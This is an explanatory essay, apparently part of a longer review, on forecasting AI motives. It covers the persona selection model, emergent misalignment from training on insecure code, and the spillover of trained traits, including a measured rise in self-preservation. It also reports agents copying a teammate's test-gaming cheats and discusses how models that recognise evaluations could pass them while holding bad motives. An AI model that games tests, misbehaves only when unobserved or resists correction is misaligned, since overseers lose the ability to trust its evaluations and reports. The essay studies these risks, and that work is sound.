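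A different forecast starts from pretraining. To predict how a story or forum discussion continues, a language model has to represent the people in it, including what they want and how they talk. According to Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, later training (post-training) mostly selects and refines one such character, the Assistant. To predict the effect of training on a question and its answer, they ask what sort of character would give that answer, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character.

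In the strictest version of this account, training works like updating a probability:

P(character | answer) ∝ P(character) × P(answer | character)

Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. A malicious programmer secretly adds a security flaw to unsuspecting users' code half the time, and a careful one does so 1% of the time. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the users had asked for flawed code, and both programmers would have supplied it 90% of the time, the probability would still be 1%.

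This explains a result that rewards alone do not. In inoculation prompting, researchers train a model on the same bad answers but change the questions to request those answers, and the bad behavior then spreads much less to other situations. There is also evidence from inside the networks. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions associated with character traits, extracted from early in pretraining, could still steer the finished assistant.

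The behavioral selection model can include all this as a prior, so the two accounts differ mainly on how much of that prior will survive as models undergo more reinforcement learning. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does. They describe an intermediate possibility in which training to keep users engaged produces a simple mechanism that switches between characters until one holds the user's attention. Each reply would sound like a person with ordinary motives, but none of the characters would have the goal of keeping the user engaged.

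### Insecure code and other lessons nobody intended

The best-known evidence for the persona account is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, whereas the original model gave none. Some of the harmful answers recommended that AI enslave humans.

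Training on secure code did not make models misaligned, and neither did training on the same flawed code when users had asked for it. This fits the idea that the model learned something about the character who gives users flawed code they didn't ask for. Other researchers found an internal feature that became more active after training that caused misalignment, and that also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Models that had only been pretrained could become misaligned too, so the effect doesn't depend on how a company trains its assistant.

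However, the strict version of the account predicts more harmful behavior than the model showed. If each flawed program counted as evidence of malice, training on 6,000 of them should have made the model malicious almost all the time, but it gave harmful answers to only a fifth of the questions. It gave them more often when the answer had to look like code. Similarly, a model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, misbehaved most when the format of a question resembled its training examples.

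Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, used this dependence on form to forecast which prompts would draw more harmful answers. They ran 822 prompts through a model before the harmful training and measured how far the model's internal response to each prompt was from its average response to the training prompts. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data. Rewriting the training data in another format, with the same content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half. When the researchers instead told models to play an evil character, distance made no difference, which counts against the idea that the training switches on such a character everywhere. The forecast is less complete than the correlation suggests, because the researchers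 reported the internal layer that gave the best result. The measure also ranks prompts without indicating how harmful the answers will be.

Ordinary post-training data can also teach models cues that nobody intended. In the Tülu 3 training data, Murray and colleagues found that the word "elucidate" occurred about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single set of coding exercises. The model trained on this data had learned to answer formally worded questions with code, even when they had nothing to do with programming. Although only 220 of roughly 940,000 examples taught the model who had made it, it sometimes credited its own developer with other companies' models. When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13.

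Marks and colleagues discuss a nearly identical arithmetic answer and suggest that the network was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable and inclined to answer no to such questions. That is possible, but this kind of explanation can account for almost any behavior after the fact, which was Gigerenzer's complaint about representativeness. The heuristic "questions in this form usually get a no" is a simpler explanation, and it predicts which questions will produce the mistake.

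Betley and colleagues regard emergent misalignment as distinct from goal misgeneralization, because the harmful answers don't serve any apparent goal. It still matters for forecasting goals, because more capable models generalized more broadly from the same narrow data. The effect was nearly absent in weaker recent models, but appeared in about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from GPT-4.1.

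### How well forecasts do

To compare methods of forecasting, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, selected 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and spitefulness. They trained three models to show more of one trait at a time, using 50 example answers for each, and measured how the other 23 changed. They call these side effects spillover:

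spillover from A to B = score on B after training for A − score on B before

Then they checked how well various predictions ranked the side effects, using a correlation where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with observed side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show trait A | 0.58 |
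| Average side effect of training for other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | about 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The side effect of training for B on A | 0.18 |

Trying the training on another model predicted the outcome best, and developers can use this method. Asking an AI system to reason about the outcome was much less informative, and asking the model about itself was worse still. A system prompt asking for the targeted trait did only as well as a prediction that ignored which trait the training targeted. Much of the change was therefore a general drift. In one model, this drift was strongly toward its state before post-training, so training on almost anything seems to have undone part of its earlier training.

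Some side effects were unwelcome and hard to predict. Training for cooperation made models more willing to help with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, although human psychology suggests the opposite. Training a model to claim that it is sentient raised its self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Reinforcement learning also produced a rather different pattern of side effects than imitation did. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona account points in the right direction but is far from complete.

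They ran each training once and used models with 9 and 120 billion parameters. The correlation of 0.71 may not hold when a developer can compare only models much weaker than the one they want to predict. They also measured traits in short answers, and predicting how spiteful a model's answers will be still falls short of predicting what it will pursue over weeks of work.

### Cheating after a teammate

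A model's behavior can depend on what other models around it are doing, which tests of a single model won't reveal. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code failed. The instructions forbade writing code merely to pass that test, but an honest agent could still submit correct code or report the fault. When agents built on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents with the same model parameters worked in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of those who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

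Vaid considers whether agents take the record as permission to cheat or learn from it how to cheat. Both seem to contribute. Among lone agents who hadn't been shown how to cheat, 30 of 68 did so after reading that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat in the record, 59 of 172 agents cheated. Agents also cheated more after seeing six honest teammates fail, 14% compared with none, although those teammates had provided neither permission nor a method. A motive to pass the check would explain that, but so would a narrower habit of trying something else when the usual approach fails.

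The habit of cheating carried over to new problems only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39%. In large networks where no submission was labeled "accepted", cheating spread on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. This looks more like a response to a cue in the environment than a lasting change of goal.

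Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, but Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and other researchers had found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A warning from an honest teammate greatly reduced cheating if it came before anyone had accepted a cheat. Among agents that received a warning, 20% cheated when the cheat had no label and 82% did when it was labeled "accepted".

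### When being tested becomes a cue

A model that can recognize tests may learn to behave differently in them, even without a plan to deceive anyone. If developers repeatedly find bad behavior in their evaluations and train against it in situations that resemble those evaluations, resemblance to a test becomes a valid cue that good behavior will be rewarded. Mallen and Shlegeris think that something like this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With enough data, a model can benefit from learning even faint signs of its environment, as Marty and colleagues' networks did. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints, a kind of annotation, to its code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

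Cues that reveal a test are strategically useful to a schemer, because it needs to behave well in tests to be deployed. An honest test that offers a reward for misbehaving can expose a reward-seeker, but a schemer that recognizes the test will refuse the offer, as will a well-behaved model. Developers who keep only the models that pass may therefore select for schemers that are good at recognizing tests, as well as for models with the motives they want.

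The loss of evidence can be calculated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a bad motive, which makes it misbehave in 5% of tempting situations except when it recognizes a test, and that otherwise it never misbehaves. If it recognizes a share r of the tests, its chance of passing any one of them despite the bad motive is

1 − 0.05(1 − r)

The table shows what 100 passed tests would then be worth.

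| Share of tests recognized | Chance of passing all 100 with the bad motive | Remaining probability of the bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| 100% | 100% | 10% |

If a model recognizes 90% of tests, developers would need about 1,000 tests to learn as much as they would from 100 unrecognized ones. If it recognizes all of them, more tests of the same kind add nothing. Barzdukas and colleagues' models similarly answered questions under one label and refused them under another, but here developers see the model's behavior under only one label.

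Developers can check whether a model relies on the cue by setting it in conflict with the task. They can add signs of a test to ordinary work, remove them from test problems, and see whether the behavior follows the signs. They can also sample real deployment records, if users' privacy allows it. Marks and colleagues report that, before releasing a model, Anthropic also looks for internal signals of traits such as deception and of awareness that an evaluation is under way. A model has much less control over these signals than over its answers, but the signals can still be misleading, particularly if developers train the model until they look right.

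### Grounds for optimism and pessimism

Optimists can point out that the unwanted habits researchers have traced so far often had identifiable causes in the data, and that changing the data reduced those habits. If models draw on characters from human writing, developers can describe better ones. Marks and colleagues report that the persona account didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, even though post-training grew substantially. Commercial pressure also requires coherent behavior only in training, evaluation and deployment, so it needn't produce a model that pursues one goal everywhere.

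Safety may also require less than full agreement with human values. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motives are those that make a model reject opportunities for rogue behavior, and that they need to work only on the dangerous inputs the model actually receives. A patchwork of heuristics could meet that standard if the relevant heuristic works when needed. It would have to work in situations that developers can't safely stage beforehand, which are also where a cue learned in training is most likely to fail.

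The pessimistic case begins with growing selection pressure. Longer reinforcement learning on harder tasks gives flawed rewards more time to outweigh what the model learned from text, and more varied tasks favor general motives over habits specific to one kind of task. More capable models are also better at recognizing tests. Finally, even harmless motives may not last. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that one copy of a model could start pursuing an ambitious goal by chance and pass it on to others through shared memory, and that this might need to happen only once. Suppose the chance of a copy developing such a goal is one in a million per day. Among 200,000 copies, the number Kokotajlo imagines working at a single company, it would happen about six times a month. The goal would still have to spread. Vaid's experiments give some reason to worry that it could, although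 what spread in them was a cheat on a programming problem, and it seldom outlasted the conversation.

Both sides can accept nearly all of the experiments because they disagree mostly about models that nobody has tested yet. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will leave more room for motives that don't belong to any character. A developer could look for such motives by saving copies of a model during training, forecasting each copy's behavior from the Assistant's apparent character, and checking whether the forecasts get worse as reinforcement learning continues.
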